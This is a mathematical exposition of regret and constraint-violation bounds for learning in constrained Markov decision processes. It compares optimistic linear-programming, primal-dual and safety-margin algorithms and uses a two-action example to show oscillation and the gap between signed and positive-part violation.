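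Write $\tilde V_d^{\pi_k}$ for the cost of the chosen policy in the optimistic model. Because the program enforces the limit there, $\tilde V_d^{\pi_k} \le \alpha$, so

$$v_k = V_d^{\pi_k} - \alpha \le V_d^{\pi_k} - \tilde V_d^{\pi_k}, \qquad [v_k]_+ \le \big|V_d^{\pi_k} - \tilde V_d^{\pi_k}\big|.$$

The excess in an episode is at most the error in that episode's cost forecast. The same reasoning for reward gives $[g_k]_+ \le |\tilde V_r^{\pi_k} - V_r^{\pi_k}|$. Each inequality holds within a single episode, so clipping at zero does not weaken the bound, and the bound does not rely on slack from other episodes. The remaining step is to sum the forecast errors.

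The value difference lemma, a standard identity in reinforcement learning, splits the error of one episode into errors at single steps:

$$V_d^{\pi_k} - \tilde V_d^{\pi_k} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^H (d_h - \tilde d_h)(s_h,a_h) + \sum_{h=1}^H \sum_{s'} (p_h - \tilde p_h)(s' \mid s_h,a_h)\,\tilde V_{d,h+1}^{\pi_k}(s')\Big].$$

The expectation follows the true environment, and $\tilde V_{d,h+1}^{\pi_k}(s')$ is the optimistic forecast of the cost still to come from $s'$. The first sum contains the errors in immediate cost, each of order $1/\sqrt n$. The second contains the cost of expecting the wrong next state. The forecast of future cost is at most of order $H$, and at most $N$ next states have positive probability, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality this part is of order

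$$H \sum_{s'} \sqrt{\frac{p_h(s' \mid s,a)}{n}} \le H\sqrt{\frac{N}{n}},$$

plus a smaller term of order $HS/n$.

If the learner takes an action in some state at some step $m$ times, the terms $1/\sqrt n$ add up to at most about $2\sqrt m$. There are $SAH$ combinations of state, action and step, and together they receive $HK$ visits. The sum over all combinations is largest when each receives the same number of visits, $K/(SA)$, and is then $2SAH\sqrt{K/(SA)} = 2H\sqrt{SAK}$. Multiplying by $H\sqrt N$ gives a total forecast error of order $\sqrt{SANH^4K}$.

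Theorem 3 of the paper states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and for every $K' \le K$, both positive-part regret and positive-part violation are at most

$$\tilde O\Big(\sqrt{SNH^4K} + (\sqrt N + H)H^2SA\Big).$$

The printed leading term lacks the factor $A$ under the root, although the paper's own lemma on visit counts contains it. The factor has to be there: a problem with one state and one step is a bandit with $A$ actions, where no learner can guarantee regret below order $\sqrt{AK}$. The second term has a similar slip, since the contributions of order $HS/n$ add up to $S^2AH^3$ and not $SAH^3$. With both corrections the bound is

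$$\tilde O\Big(\sqrt{SANH^4K} + \sqrt N H^2SA + S^2AH^3\Big).$$

For $S = A = N = H = 10$, the leading term is about $3{,}162\sqrt K$, compared with $1{,}000\sqrt K$ as printed. The number of constraints appears only inside the logarithm. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* credits Yu and colleagues (2025) with reducing the regret bound's dependence on the horizon for episode-level constraints, based on the variance of the total return.

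### How optimism breaks the limit

In the two-action example, suppose the learner knows everything except the cost of the fast action. Costs in the example are not random, so its average is exactly 1 and its lowered estimate is $1-b$ for some margin $b$. The program then maximises $x$ subject to $(1-b)x \le 0.5$, and the learner plays fast with probability

$$x = \frac{0.5}{1-b}, \qquad \text{an excess of} \quad x - 0.5 = \frac{0.5\,b}{1-b},$$

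or with probability 1 while $b \ge 0.5$.

Ignoring logarithms, the margin is $b = 1/\sqrt n$ after $n$ plays of fast. The learner plays fast in roughly half of all episodes, so in episode $k$ the margin is about $\sqrt{2/k}$ and the excess is about half of that, $1/\sqrt{2k}$. It plays fast with probability 0.57 in episode 100 and 0.507 in episode 10,000. The total excess is about $\sqrt{2K}$, or 140 after 10,000 episodes. If the learner also had to learn that slow has zero cost, it would lower both cost estimates, and the total would roughly double.

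Including the logarithms, with the paper's formula for $L$ and $\delta = 0.05$, makes the margin about 5.5 times as wide. The learner then plays only fast for roughly the first 120 episodes, and the total reaches about 780.

In this example, all 10,000 episodes exceed the limit even though the algorithm is working as intended. The best safe policy uses the whole allowance, so a learner that tries to do the same while underestimating the cost of *fast* will overshoot. Whenever the limit binds, an optimistic learner tends to exceed it for as long as costs remain uncertain. It also earns about 140 more than the best safe policy, so its signed regret is about −140 and its positive-part regret is 0. Planning with the least favourable costs would instead underuse the allowance and give up reward.

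An optimistic planner can also adjust the constraint limit it plans with. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) raises this limit by a fixed amount when the final policy is allowed to exceed the true limit slightly, and lowers it when no violation is allowed.

### A smaller program with a bonus

The extended program has of order $S^2AH$ variables and as many constraints, and the learner must solve it $K$ times. OptCMDP-bonus reduces both to order $SAH$. It plans with the observed transition frequencies $\bar p$ and shifts the uncertainty about them into the rewards and costs, through a single bonus

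$$b_h(s,a) = \beta_h(s,a) + H\sum_{s'} \beta^p_h(s,a,s').$$

The learner adds the bonus to every average reward and subtracts it from every average cost. Only one set of transitions remains, so the learner can use the ordinary linear program for a known CMDP.

The bonus includes the factor $H$ because the future cost can be as large as $H$. Putting a share $\eta$ of the probability on the wrong next states therefore changes the expected future cost by at most $H\eta$, and the bonus subtracts at least that much from the current cost. As a result, each policy's estimated cost is at most its true cost, and $\pi^\star$ again satisfies the program's constraints in every episode.

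However, the lowered costs can be far below zero. An episode's true cost lies between 0 and $H$, but its forecast can be as low as about $-\sqrt S H^2$. Algorithms for unconstrained problems avoid this by replacing negative forecasts with zero at each step of backward induction. Efroni and colleagues found no way to do the same in a program over occupancy measures, and left open whether any polynomial-time method exists.

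Without this truncation, errors in the transitions multiply errors in the forecasts, and the total forecast error $X$ appears on both sides of the bound:

$$X \le u + w\sqrt X, \qquad w = \sqrt{NAH^5}\,S,$$

where $u$ contains the $\sqrt K$ term. Solving for $X$ gives a bound of order $u + w^2$. Since $w$ does not depend on $K$, the leading term stays the same. Theorem 4 of the paper accordingly replaces only the constant term of Theorem 3, by $S^2H^4A(NH+S)$. The following table compares the two algorithms, with the missing factors restored, numerical constants set to 1 and logarithms ignored.

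| | OptCMDP | OptCMDP-bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Variables in the program | $S^2AH$ | $SAH$ |
| Term that grows with K | $\sqrt{SANH^4K}$ | $\sqrt{SANH^4K}$ |
| Terms that do not | $\sqrt N H^2SA + S^2AH^3$ | $S^2H^4A(NH+S)$ |
| Variables when S = A = N = H = 10 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Episodes until the bound falls below the trivial $HK$ | about 266,000 | about 113 million |

In this case the bonus shrinks the program by a factor of 10, but the guarantee is vacuous for the first 113 million episodes. This figure comes from the proof, and the algorithm may well do better in practice.

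Even the smaller program takes too much computation when there are many states. Stradi and colleagues raise a similar objection to a related method for CMDPs with adversarial losses, because it also solves a linear program in every episode and so needs more computation than a primal-dual procedure. Efroni and colleagues proposed two less computationally demanding algorithms based on multipliers in the same paper, but could bound only their signed totals.

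### Logarithmic totals under a gap condition

Bounds of order $\sqrt K$ hold even for the hardest problems of a given size, and a learner may do much better on an easy one. In an ordinary bandit, if the best action beats every other by a fixed gap, regret can grow as slowly as $\log K$. A CMDP has no such gap between policies, because policies that randomise slightly differently can have values arbitrarily close to the optimum.

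Jiang and Ye (2024), in *Achieving Õ(1/ε) Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process*, measure the gap between corners of the linear program instead. They use the smallest loss of reward from banning state-action pairs required for the optimum, and the smallest change in the program's value from dropping constraints that affect it. Both are 0.5 in the two-action example, because removing the fast action lowers the best reward from 0.5 to 0 and removing the limit raises it from 0.5 to 1.

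Their main algorithm learns from a generative model, a simulator that returns a random reward, cost and next state for any requested state and action. It first looks for one optimal corner by removing state-action pairs from the estimated program one by one, putting a pair back if the estimated best reward drops by more than the estimation error can explain. It prunes the constraints in a similar way. Once there are enough samples to make the error small compared with the gaps, the remaining pairs and constraints form a system of linear equations whose solution is an optimal policy.

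The algorithm then solves these equations again in each of $N$ rounds (here $N$ counts rounds, not next states). In round $n$, the limit for a cost is the unused part of the total allowance $N\alpha$ divided by the $N-n+1$ rounds remaining. Later rounds may therefore use more if earlier ones used too little, and must use less if earlier ones used too much. Jiang and Ye bound the total errors for reward and for each cost by order $\log N$, whereas with a fixed limit, errors of order $1/\sqrt n$ would add up to order $\sqrt N$.

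These totals are signed and taken in expectation, and they stay small because positive and negative terms offset each other. The estimates in round $n$ are still off by about $1/\sqrt n$, so with noisy costs the positive parts can add up to order $\sqrt N$. The result is more useful for finding one good policy at the end. To get within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward while exceeding the limit by at most $\varepsilon$, the algorithm needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ samples, up to logarithmic factors, instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$. The other factors in the bound can be large, because they grow as the gaps shrink and as the linear equations become nearly singular.

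Jiang and Ye extend this sample bound to episodic problems and to learners without a simulator. *Adaptive Resolving Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximations* (2025) applies the approach to function approximation. Its logarithmic violation bound is for the average of the solutions over all rounds, so it too allows slack in some rounds to offset violations in others.

A gap of this kind does not give OptCMDP a logarithmic positive-part total. In the two-action example both gaps are 0.5, yet the total grows like $\sqrt{2K}$. The learner knows from the start which actions to mix, but its error in the mixing proportion shrinks only like $1/\sqrt k$. Step-wise constraints are different because the learner can discard an unsafe action altogether. For these constraints, *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* proves a positive-part bound that is polylogarithmic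 in $K$ when there is a fixed positive cost gap.

In *Doubly-Optimistic Play for Safe Linear Bandits*, Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama (2022) study a learner that is optimistic about both rewards and costs in one-step problems where both are linear. They bound lost reward and net safety violation by order $\log^2 T$ over $T$ rounds, but only "up to any finite precision". The two-action example shows why such a qualification matters. Ignoring logarithms, the total violation is about 100 after about 5,000 episodes. Each later episode exceeds the limit by less than 0.01, but the total keeps growing like $\sqrt K$.

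## Primal-dual learning: why its signed totals are small while single episodes stay unsafe

OptDual-CMDP and OptPrimalDual-CMDP are the two algorithms of Efroni and colleagues that need less computation. Instead of solving a linear program before every episode, they weight cost by a multiplier $\lambda$ that they adjust after each episode. Their signed totals grow like $\sqrt K$, but the policies they play can keep exceeding the limit by the same amount forever, even if the learner knows the environment perfectly.

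### Adjusting the price

The dual method solves the ordinary MDP with reward $r - \lambda d$ at the current price and then corrects the price:

$$\pi_k \in \arg\max_\pi \big(V_r^\pi - \lambda_k V_d^\pi\big), \qquad \lambda_{k+1} = [\lambda_k + \eta\, v_k]_+ ,$$

where $v_k$ is the excess in episode $k$, $\eta > 0$ is a step size and the price starts at 0. A policy that exceeds the limit makes cost dearer for the next one, and a policy with slack makes it cheaper. Efroni and colleagues describe this as a game in which the agent tries to raise the Lagrangian and the multiplier moves down its gradient, which is $-v_k$.

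OptDual-CMDP uses optimistic estimates in both formulas. Because the multiplier combines reward and cost into one score, backward induction can pick, for each state and action, the plausible transitions with the highest future score, so the algorithm needs no extended linear program. The step size is $\eta = \rho/(H\sqrt{IK})$, where $\rho = (V^\star - V_r^{\bar\pi})/\xi$ is an upper bound on the optimal multiplier. The learner therefore needs a value for $\rho$ in advance, although $\rho$ depends on the unknown environment.

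The dual method still plans from scratch in every episode. The primal-dual method makes one small change to the current policy instead:

$$\pi_{k+1,h}(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi_{k,h}(a \mid s)\, \exp\!\big(\zeta\, Q^k_h(s,a)\big)}{\sum_b \pi_{k,h}(b \mid s)\, \exp\!\big(\zeta\, Q^k_h(s,b)\big)}.$$

Here $\zeta$ is a second step size, and $Q^k_h(s,a)$ is the expected reward from step $h$ onwards, minus $\lambda_k$ times the expected cost over the same steps, if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows $\pi_k$. Each update shifts probability towards actions with higher $Q^k_h$. In the two-action example, with $x = 0.5$, $\lambda = 0$ and $\zeta = 0.01$, one update raises the probability of playing fast from 0.5 to 0.5025.

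To compute these scores, OptPrimalDual-CMDP only has to evaluate the current policy, once for reward and once for each cost. It works backwards through the episode and, unlike OptCMDP-bonus, can replace negative forecasts with zero at each step. It also caps each multiplier.

Practitioners prefer primal-dual methods mainly because they scale to large problems. The linear program for a problem with a million states, 10 actions and 100 steps has at least a billion variables. A gradient-like step also works when a neural network represents the policy, and Müller and colleagues note that most modern deep-learning methods for CMDPs follow primal-dual schemes. *Provably Efficient Safe Exploration via Primal-Dual Policy Optimization* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2020) also favors the small step over full planning, because finding a near-optimal policy for every value of the Lagrange multiplier requires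 running a complete reinforcement learning algorithm as a subroutine, which is impractical during online learning.

### Why the signed total stays small

The price keeps a running record of the excess. Since $[y]_+ \ge y$, each update gives $\lambda_{k+1} - \lambda_k \ge \eta\, v_k$. Adding these inequalities over all episodes cancels every intermediate price, and because $\lambda_1 = 0$,

$$S_K = \sum_{k=1}^K v_k \le \frac{\lambda_{K+1}}{\eta}.$$

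If the price stays bounded and $\eta$ is of order $1/\sqrt K$, the signed violation is at most of order $\sqrt K$.

The Slater gap keeps the price bounded. At price $\lambda_k$, the chosen policy does at least as well as the safest policy $\bar\pi$, which stays under the limit by $\xi$:

$$V_r^{\pi_k} - \lambda_k v_k \ge V_r^{\bar\pi} + \lambda_k \xi, \qquad \text{so} \qquad v_k \le \frac{H}{\lambda_k} - \xi.$$

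Once the Lagrange multiplier exceeds $H/\xi$, the excess is negative and the multiplier falls. One update can raise the multiplier by at most $\eta H$, so it never exceeds $H/\xi + \eta H$. In the two-action example with $\eta = 0.01$, this caps the multiplier at 2.01 and the signed violation at 201, however many episodes the learner plays.

The same update controls regret. The best safe policy pays no charge at any price, so $V_r^{\pi_k} - \lambda_k v_k \ge V^\star$, and the reward lost in episode $k$ is at most $-\lambda_k v_k$. Squaring the price update gives

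$$\lambda_{k+1}^2 \le \lambda_k^2 + 2\eta\lambda_k v_k + \eta^2 v_k^2 .$$

Summing over the episodes and using $|v_k| \le H$ yields

$$R_K \le -\sum_{k=1}^K \lambda_k v_k \le \frac{\eta H^2 K}{2}.$$

A larger step tightens the bound on violation but loosens the bound on regret. A step of order $1/\sqrt K$ makes both bounds grow like $\sqrt K$.

In an unknown environment, the learner updates the multiplier $\lambda$ using the estimated constraint violation. The true signed total is then at most $\lambda_{K+1}/\eta$ plus the total estimation error, which optimism keeps to order $\sqrt{SANH^4K}$, as in the analysis of OptCMDP. The dual method controls only the sum of the estimated violations, whereas OptCMDP requires the estimated violation to be at most zero in every episode.

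### Why the cap has to exceed the optimal multiplier

The proof changes slightly when the algorithm updates the policy in small steps. The current policy is then no longer the best response to the dual variable, so the dual variable could grow larger than the argument above allows, which would make the scores $Q$ large. OptPrimalDual-CMDP therefore caps the dual variable at some $\Lambda$. When the cap binds, however, further excess no longer increases the dual variable, and the sum no longer telescopes.

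Efroni and colleagues instead compare the running price with a fixed price $\lambda$. Applying the squared update to the distance $(\lambda_k - \lambda)^2$ gives, for every $\lambda$ between 0 and $\Lambda$,

$$R_K + \lambda S_K \le \frac{\lambda^2}{2\eta} + \frac{\eta H^2K}{2} + E_K ,$$

where $E_K$ is the total by which the policies fall short of the best safe policy at the running price. For a known model with one cost, the multiplicative steps keep $E_K$ below $\sqrt{2H^4(1+\Lambda)^2K\ln A}$. Setting $\lambda = \Lambda$ and using the earlier inequality $R_K \ge -\lambda^\star S_K$ bounds the signed violation by the right-hand side divided by $\Lambda - \lambda^\star$.

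This argument gives no bound if the cap equals the optimal multiplier. The lemma that Efroni and colleagues use requires a cap of at least $2\lambda^\star$, but their algorithm sets the cap to $\rho$, which is only guaranteed to be at least $\lambda^\star$. In the two-action example, $\rho$ and $\lambda^\star$ both equal 1. With the model known and the paper's step sizes, the algorithm's multiplier reaches 1 after roughly 440 episodes and stays there. Both actions then have the same score, so the policy stops changing and keeps choosing fast with probability about 0.83. This policy exceeds the limit by 0.33 in every later episode, so even the signed total grows linearly.

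A larger cap fixes the proof. Efroni and colleagues remark that similar arguments work for any cap above $\rho$. Ding and colleagues use a cap of $2H/\xi$, which is always at least $2\lambda^\star$.

### The bounds

Theorem 5 of Efroni and colleagues covers OptDual-CMDP and Theorem 6 covers OptPrimalDual-CMDP. The table gives the terms that grow with $K$, ignoring logarithms. As with OptCMDP, the printed bounds lack a factor $A$ under the root, which the table restores. The entry for OptPrimalDual-CMDP assumes a cap of order $\rho$ that is large enough for the proof. The last three rows restate related bounds in the same notation.

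| Algorithm | Regret | Signed violation |
|---|---|---|
| OptDual-CMDP | $\sqrt{SANH^4K} + \rho\sqrt{IH^2K}$ | $(1+1/\rho)\sqrt{ISANH^4K}$ |
| OptPrimalDual-CMDP | $\sqrt{SANH^4K} + (1+I\rho)\sqrt{H^4K}$ | $(1+1/\rho)\sqrt{ISANH^4K} + I\sqrt{H^4K}$ |
| OPDOP, linear model with $d$ features | $dH^3\sqrt K$ | $dH^3\sqrt K$ |
| OPDOP, finitely many states | $SH^3\sqrt{AK}$ | $SH^3\sqrt{AK}$ |
| Upper-confidence primal-dual | $SH^2\sqrt{AK}$ | $SH^2\sqrt{AK}$ |

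These bounds are no smaller than OptCMDP's, although they limit only the signed total, which is a weaker measure than OptCMDP's positive-part total. For $S = A = N = H = 10$ and $I = \rho = 1$, the violation bound is about $6{,}325\sqrt K$ for OptDual-CMDP and $3{,}162\sqrt K$ for OptCMDP. The advantage of primal-dual learning is that it requires less computation.

OPDOP, the algorithm of Ding and colleagues, extends the approach to problems with infinitely many states. It assumes that transitions, rewards and costs are linear in known features, and estimates the unknown weights by least squares with an optimistic bonus. The number of features $d$ replaces the number of states in the bound. Before each policy step, the algorithm mixes in a small share of the uniform policy so no action's probability gets close to zero. Its violation measure is the positive part of the signed sum, $[S_K]_+$.

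*Upper Confidence Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning for CMDP with Adversarial Loss* (Qiu, Wei and colleagues, 2020) allows the reward function to change arbitrarily between episodes, while the costs follow a fixed distribution. Each update adds the estimated excess to the multiplier with step size 1, which makes this the simplest case of the telescoping argument. The multiplier is therefore at least as large as the signed total of these estimates, so an upper bound on the multiplier also bounds the total. The policy step multiplies rewards by $H\sqrt K$ to balance the larger multiplier. Qiu and colleagues also replace Slater's condition with a weaker one, which requires the optimal multipliers to stay bounded when rewards are averaged over any stretch of $\sqrt K$ episodes. The costs cannot also change arbitrarily, because earlier counterexamples show that no algorithm could then keep both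 totals sublinear.

The last step of the proof for capped multipliers also breaks when rewards change between episodes, because the inequality $R_K \ge -\lambda^\star S_K$ uses one optimal multiplier for one fixed reward function. *Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Algorithm for Learning Linear Mixture CMDPs with Adversarial Rewards* (2026) points out that extending this inequality to changing rewards is difficult unless the learner knows each episode's reward function beforehand. For another linear model with adversarial losses, *Primal-Dual Policy Optimization for Linear CMDPs with Adversarial Losses* (2026) proves bounds of order $K^{3/4}$ on regret and on the positive part of the signed violation.

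For fixed rewards and finitely many states, *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* reduces the violation caused by estimation errors to order $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$. With $S = A = N = H = 10$, this term is a tenth of the corresponding term $\sqrt{SANH^4K}$. The total bound also includes an optimisation error and an allowance for any loosening of the limit. This newer bound also applies only to $[S_K]_+$.

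### 5,100 unsafe episodes with a known model

Suppose the learner knows the two-action example exactly and uses the dual method for 10,000 episodes. The paper's formula gives a step size of 0.01. The best response is the fast action when the dual variable is below 1 and the slow action when it is above 1. At exactly 1 the two actions tie, and the learner picks the fast one.

Each fast episode exceeds the limit by 0.5 and raises the price by 0.005. After 200 fast episodes the price is 1. The learner plays fast once more because of the tie, which raises the price to 1.005. It then plays slow, which brings the price back to 1, and the two actions alternate for the remaining 9,800 episodes. In total it plays fast 5,100 times and slow 4,900 times:

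- signed violation: $0.5 \times (5{,}100 - 4{,}900) = 100$
- positive-part violation: $0.5 \times 5{,}100 = 2{,}550$
- signed regret: $0.5 \times (4{,}900 - 5{,}100) = -100$
- positive-part regret: $0.5 \times 4{,}900 = 2{,}450$

The signed violation equals the final Lagrange multiplier divided by the step size, $1/0.01 = 100$, consistent with the telescoping argument. All of it comes from the first 200 episodes. Later episodes add nothing on net to the signed total, even though every second episode exceeds the limit by 0.5.

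The tie has little to do with this. If the step size makes the price jump over 1 without landing on it, the learner still alternates. A different step size does not help either:

| Step size $\eta$ | Fast episodes before alternation | Signed violation | Positive-part violation | Positive-part regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| 0.01 | 200 | 100 | 2,550 | 2,450 |
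| 0.1 | 20 | 10 | 2,505 | 2,495 |

The learner has nothing left to discover in this example, so more data cannot stop the oscillation. Solving a linear program would immediately give $x = 0.5$, which never exceeds the limit. The dual method cannot play that policy because backward induction selects a single action in each state, and the optimal policy has to randomise.

This problem is not specific to the example. Suppose that no deterministic policy is optimal in some CMDP. There are finitely many deterministic policies, so each of them either exceeds the limit by at least some $c > 0$ or respects it and earns at least some $g > 0$ less than $V^\star$. At most $P_K/c$ episodes can be unsafe, and together they gain at most $\lambda^\star P_K$ over the best safe policy. All other episodes lose at least $g$ each, so

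$$R_K \ge g\Big(K - \frac{P_K}{c}\Big) - \lambda^\star P_K, \qquad \text{or} \qquad P_K \ge \frac{gK - R_K}{g/c + \lambda^\star}.$$

If regret is sublinear, the positive-part violation must grow linearly. In the example, $g = c = 0.5$ and $\lambda^\star = 1$, so the right-hand side is $5{,}100/2 = 2{,}550$, which equals the total above. The argument applies to any learner that plays a deterministic policy in every episode, whether or not the model is known.

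### Small policy steps still circle the optimum

OptPrimalDual-CMDP avoids this obstacle because its policies randomise, but in the example its updates circle the optimum without settling there. Suppose again that the learner knows the model and starts at $x = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 0$, with both step sizes of 0.01 and a cap of 2.

The Lagrange multiplier on cost starts at 0, so the learner shifts probability towards fast and the multiplier begins to rise. When the multiplier reaches 1, the learner stops increasing $x$, but by then $x$ is about 0.9, well above the limit of 0.5. The multiplier keeps rising until $x$ falls back to 0.5, reaching a value close to 2. Because the multiplier is so high, the learner overshoots in the other direction, lowering $x$ to about 0.1 while the multiplier falls back towards 0. The cycle repeats.

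For small steps of equal size, the updates leave the quantity

$$\tfrac12(1-\lambda)^2 - \tfrac12\ln\!\big(4x(1-x)\big)$$

almost unchanged. It is 0 at the optimum, where $x = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 1$, and 0.5 at the starting point. The learner therefore keeps roughly the same distance from the optimum throughout. Setting $\lambda = 1$ in the formula gives the extremes of $x$, about 0.10 and 0.90.

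One cycle takes about 1,400 episodes. The multiplier rises by 2 during the unsafe half of each cycle, so with a step size of 0.01 the excesses in that half add up to $2/0.01 = 200$. The slack in the safe half then cancels them. After 10,000 episodes, or about seven cycles, the positive-part violation is about 1,400, while the signed violation has never been much above 200.

Longer runs with smaller steps do not reduce the average positive-part violation. With both step sizes equal to $1/\sqrt K$, each cycle lasts about $14\sqrt K$ episodes and adds $2\sqrt K$ to the positive-part total, which therefore grows like $0.14K$. Smaller steps slow the oscillation without shrinking it. This matches simulations by Müller and colleagues, in which larger steps made the oscillation faster but did not change its size.

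### Averaging the policies

The standard reply is that these methods are meant to produce a good average, and they do. The mixture policy, drawn at random from all $K$ policies, has an expected excess of $S_K/K$, which is 0.01 in the example with alternating actions.

Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, object that using the mixture requires storing every policy from training, and that the policy drawn from it may still far exceed the limit. They illustrate the oscillation on a two-armed constrained bandit and note that practitioners normally deploy the final policy instead of the mixture.

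In small problems there is a way round these two objections. As the proof of Efroni and colleagues uses, the average of the occupancy measures is itself the occupancy measure of a single policy:

$$\bar\pi_h(a \mid s) = \frac{\sum_k q_h^{\pi_k}(s,a)}{\sum_k \sum_b q_h^{\pi_k}(s,b)}.$$

This policy has the same expected reward and cost as the mixture, but the agent doesn't have to store a collection of policies or draw one at the start of each episode. Computing it exactly requires knowing how often each policy visits each state, which depends on the true transitions. A learner has only estimates of those transitions, and the computation is usually infeasible for large problems with neural-network policies.

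Whether the average is good enough depends on where the learning happens. If an engineer trains the agent in a simulator, violations during training harm nobody, and a signed bound is enough to certify the mixture afterwards. If the agent learns by driving a real car or treating real patients, the 5,100 unsafe episodes have already happened by the time anyone can compute the average.

Having the agent play the running average during learning works well when the model is known. In the example, the running average exceeds the limit by 0.5 in each of the first 200 episodes and by about $100/k$ in episode $k$ after that, for a positive-part total of about 490. In an unknown environment, playing the average undermines the exploration that the proofs rely on. The standard bound on forecast errors assumes that the agent plays $\pi_k$ in episode $k$, but $\pi_k$ would have a weight of only $1/k$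 in the average, so the agent would collect little data on the states and actions that $\pi_k$ favours.

Efroni and colleagues attributed the weaker guarantee for OptDual-CMDP to the convergence theory of dual gradient descent, and did not think a sharper proof for the same algorithm would be enough. They left open whether Lagrangian methods could achieve bounds without cancellation. Müller and colleagues later asked more specifically whether an efficient primal-dual algorithm can keep both positive-part regret and positive-part violation sublinear in an unknown CMDP. Achieving this requires changing the updates so that the oscillation dies out.

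## Safety margins: a signed total that stays bounded

A learner can improve on the primal-dual bounds without making the oscillation die out, by keeping the signed total violation from growing like $\sqrt K$. It plans with the limit $\alpha - \varepsilon_k$ instead of $\alpha$, where the safety margin $\varepsilon_k$ shrinks over time. The learner still violates the constraint early on, but the slack it leaves later cancels the excess.

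### How later slack repays earlier excess

With a margin, the price update becomes

$$\lambda_{k+1} = [\lambda_k + \eta\,(v_k + \varepsilon_k)]_+ ,$$

and the telescoping argument now gives

$$S_K \le \frac{\lambda_{K+1}}{\eta} - \sum_{k=1}^K \varepsilon_k .$$

The learner from the previous section that knows the two-action example and uses a step size of 0.01 ends 10,000 episodes with a signed violation of 100. With a margin of 0.01 in every episode, a fast episode raises its Lagrange multiplier by 0.0051 and a slow one lowers it by 0.0049. The multiplier still takes about 200 fast episodes to reach 1, and by then the signed total is close to 100. After that, the learner plays fast in only 49% of episodes, so the total falls by an average of 0.01 per episode and is back to about 0 by episode 10,000. Over the whole run, the learner plays fast about 5,000 times instead of 5,100. This reduces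 its reward by 100 units, but its positive-part violation only falls from 2,550 to 2,500.

A fixed margin has to be chosen for a particular run length. If this run stops after 200 episodes, the signed total is still nearly 100, and if it continues past 10,000, the learner keeps giving up reward unnecessarily. In an unknown environment, forecast errors also add about $1/\sqrt k$ to the total in episode $k$. A margin of $c/\sqrt k$ shrinks at the same rate, and these margins add up to about $2c\sqrt K$ over $K$ episodes. If $c$ is large enough, they outweigh both the errors and the price, and the signed total stays below a constant.

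### OptPess-PrimalDual

Liu and colleagues took this idea from work on constrained bandits and built it into an algorithm for unknown CMDPs, OptPess-PrimalDual. It is optimistic about rewards, costs and transitions, and the margin is its only source of pessimism. The learner must know the cost $c^0 < \alpha$ of some strictly safe policy, but it need not know the policy itself. (OptPess-LP, the other algorithm in the same paper, does need the policy, and in return respects the limit in every episode with high probability.)

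As in OptCMDP-bonus, the learner first shifts its average rewards and costs by a bonus:

$$\tilde r = \bar r + (1+HS)\beta, \qquad \tilde d = \bar d - (1+HS)\beta, \qquad \beta = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(K/\delta')}{\max(n,1)}}, \qquad \delta' = \frac{\delta}{16S^2AH}.$$

With the observed transition frequencies, these give forecasts $\tilde V_r^\pi$ and $\tilde V_d^\pi$ for every policy. The learner then picks a policy by backward induction and updates a running account $\lambda$ of excess plus margins:

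$$\pi_k \in \arg\max_\pi \Big(\tilde V_r^\pi - \frac{\lambda_k}{\eta_k}\tilde V_d^\pi\Big), \qquad \lambda_{k+1} = \big[\lambda_k + \hat V_d^{\pi_k} + \varepsilon_k - \alpha\big]_+ .$$

Here $\hat V_d$ is the cost forecast with negative values replaced by zero, and $\eta_k = (\alpha - c^0)H\sqrt k$. The policy step weights cost by $\lambda_k/\eta_k$, so $\lambda_k$ can grow like $\sqrt k$ while the weight stays bounded. In the version that Liu and colleagues published at NeurIPS, the policy step also truncates the forecasts. Backward induction cannot solve the resulting problem in general, because a truncated total is no longer a sum over steps. A later revision removes the truncation from the policy step but keeps it in the update of $\lambda_k$.

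The margin is

$$\varepsilon_k = 5H^2\sqrt{S^3A}\;\frac{L_k+1}{\sqrt{k\,L_k}}, \qquad L_k = \ln\frac{k}{\delta'} .$$

Its odd form makes the sum easy to compute, since the integral of $\varepsilon_k$ is exactly $10H^2\sqrt{S^3A\,k\,L_k}$ plus a constant.

### Why the √K terms cancel

Splitting each true cost into its forecast and the forecast's error, and then telescoping the account, gives

$$S_K \le \underbrace{\sum_{k=1}^K \big(V_d^{\pi_k} - \hat V_d^{\pi_k}\big)}_{\text{forecast errors}} + \lambda_{K+1} - \sum_{k=1}^K \varepsilon_k .$$

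The forecast errors sum to at most $8H^2\sqrt{S^3AK L_K}$ plus terms that grow only with powers of $\ln K$. The reasoning is the same as for OptCMDP, but the bound has a looser dependence on the number of states.

The account is harder to bound because the tightened problem may have no solution at first. If the margin exceeds the slack $\alpha - c^0$, the known safe cost $c^0$ is above the tightened limit. Let $C$ be the episode from which the margin stays below half the slack. After that, some policy stays under the tightened limit by at least $(\alpha-c^0)/2$, and the chosen policy must score at least as well as that one under the current weight on cost. Once the account exceeds about $8H^2\sqrt k$, it therefore tends to fall by at least $(\alpha - c^0)/4$ per episode. This bounds the account by $8H^2\sqrt K$, plus its growth during the first $C$ episodes, plus small terms.

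The margins add up to at least $10H^2\sqrt{S^3AKL_K}$ minus a constant. This offsets the forecast errors and leaves $2H^2\sqrt{S^3AKL_K}$, which is enough to offset the account's $8H^2\sqrt K$ if there are at least two states and two actions. Only the amount accumulated before episode $C$ remains, and it does not depend on $K$.

Theorem 4.1 of the paper states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

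$$R_K = \tilde O\Big(\frac{H^3}{\alpha - c^0}\sqrt{S^3AK} + \frac{H^5S^3A}{(\alpha-c^0)^2}\Big), \qquad [S_K]_+ = O\Big(C(H-\alpha) + H^2\sqrt{S^3A\,C}\Big).$$

The "bounded violation" in this theorem is thus the positive part of a signed sum, not the total of the breaches.

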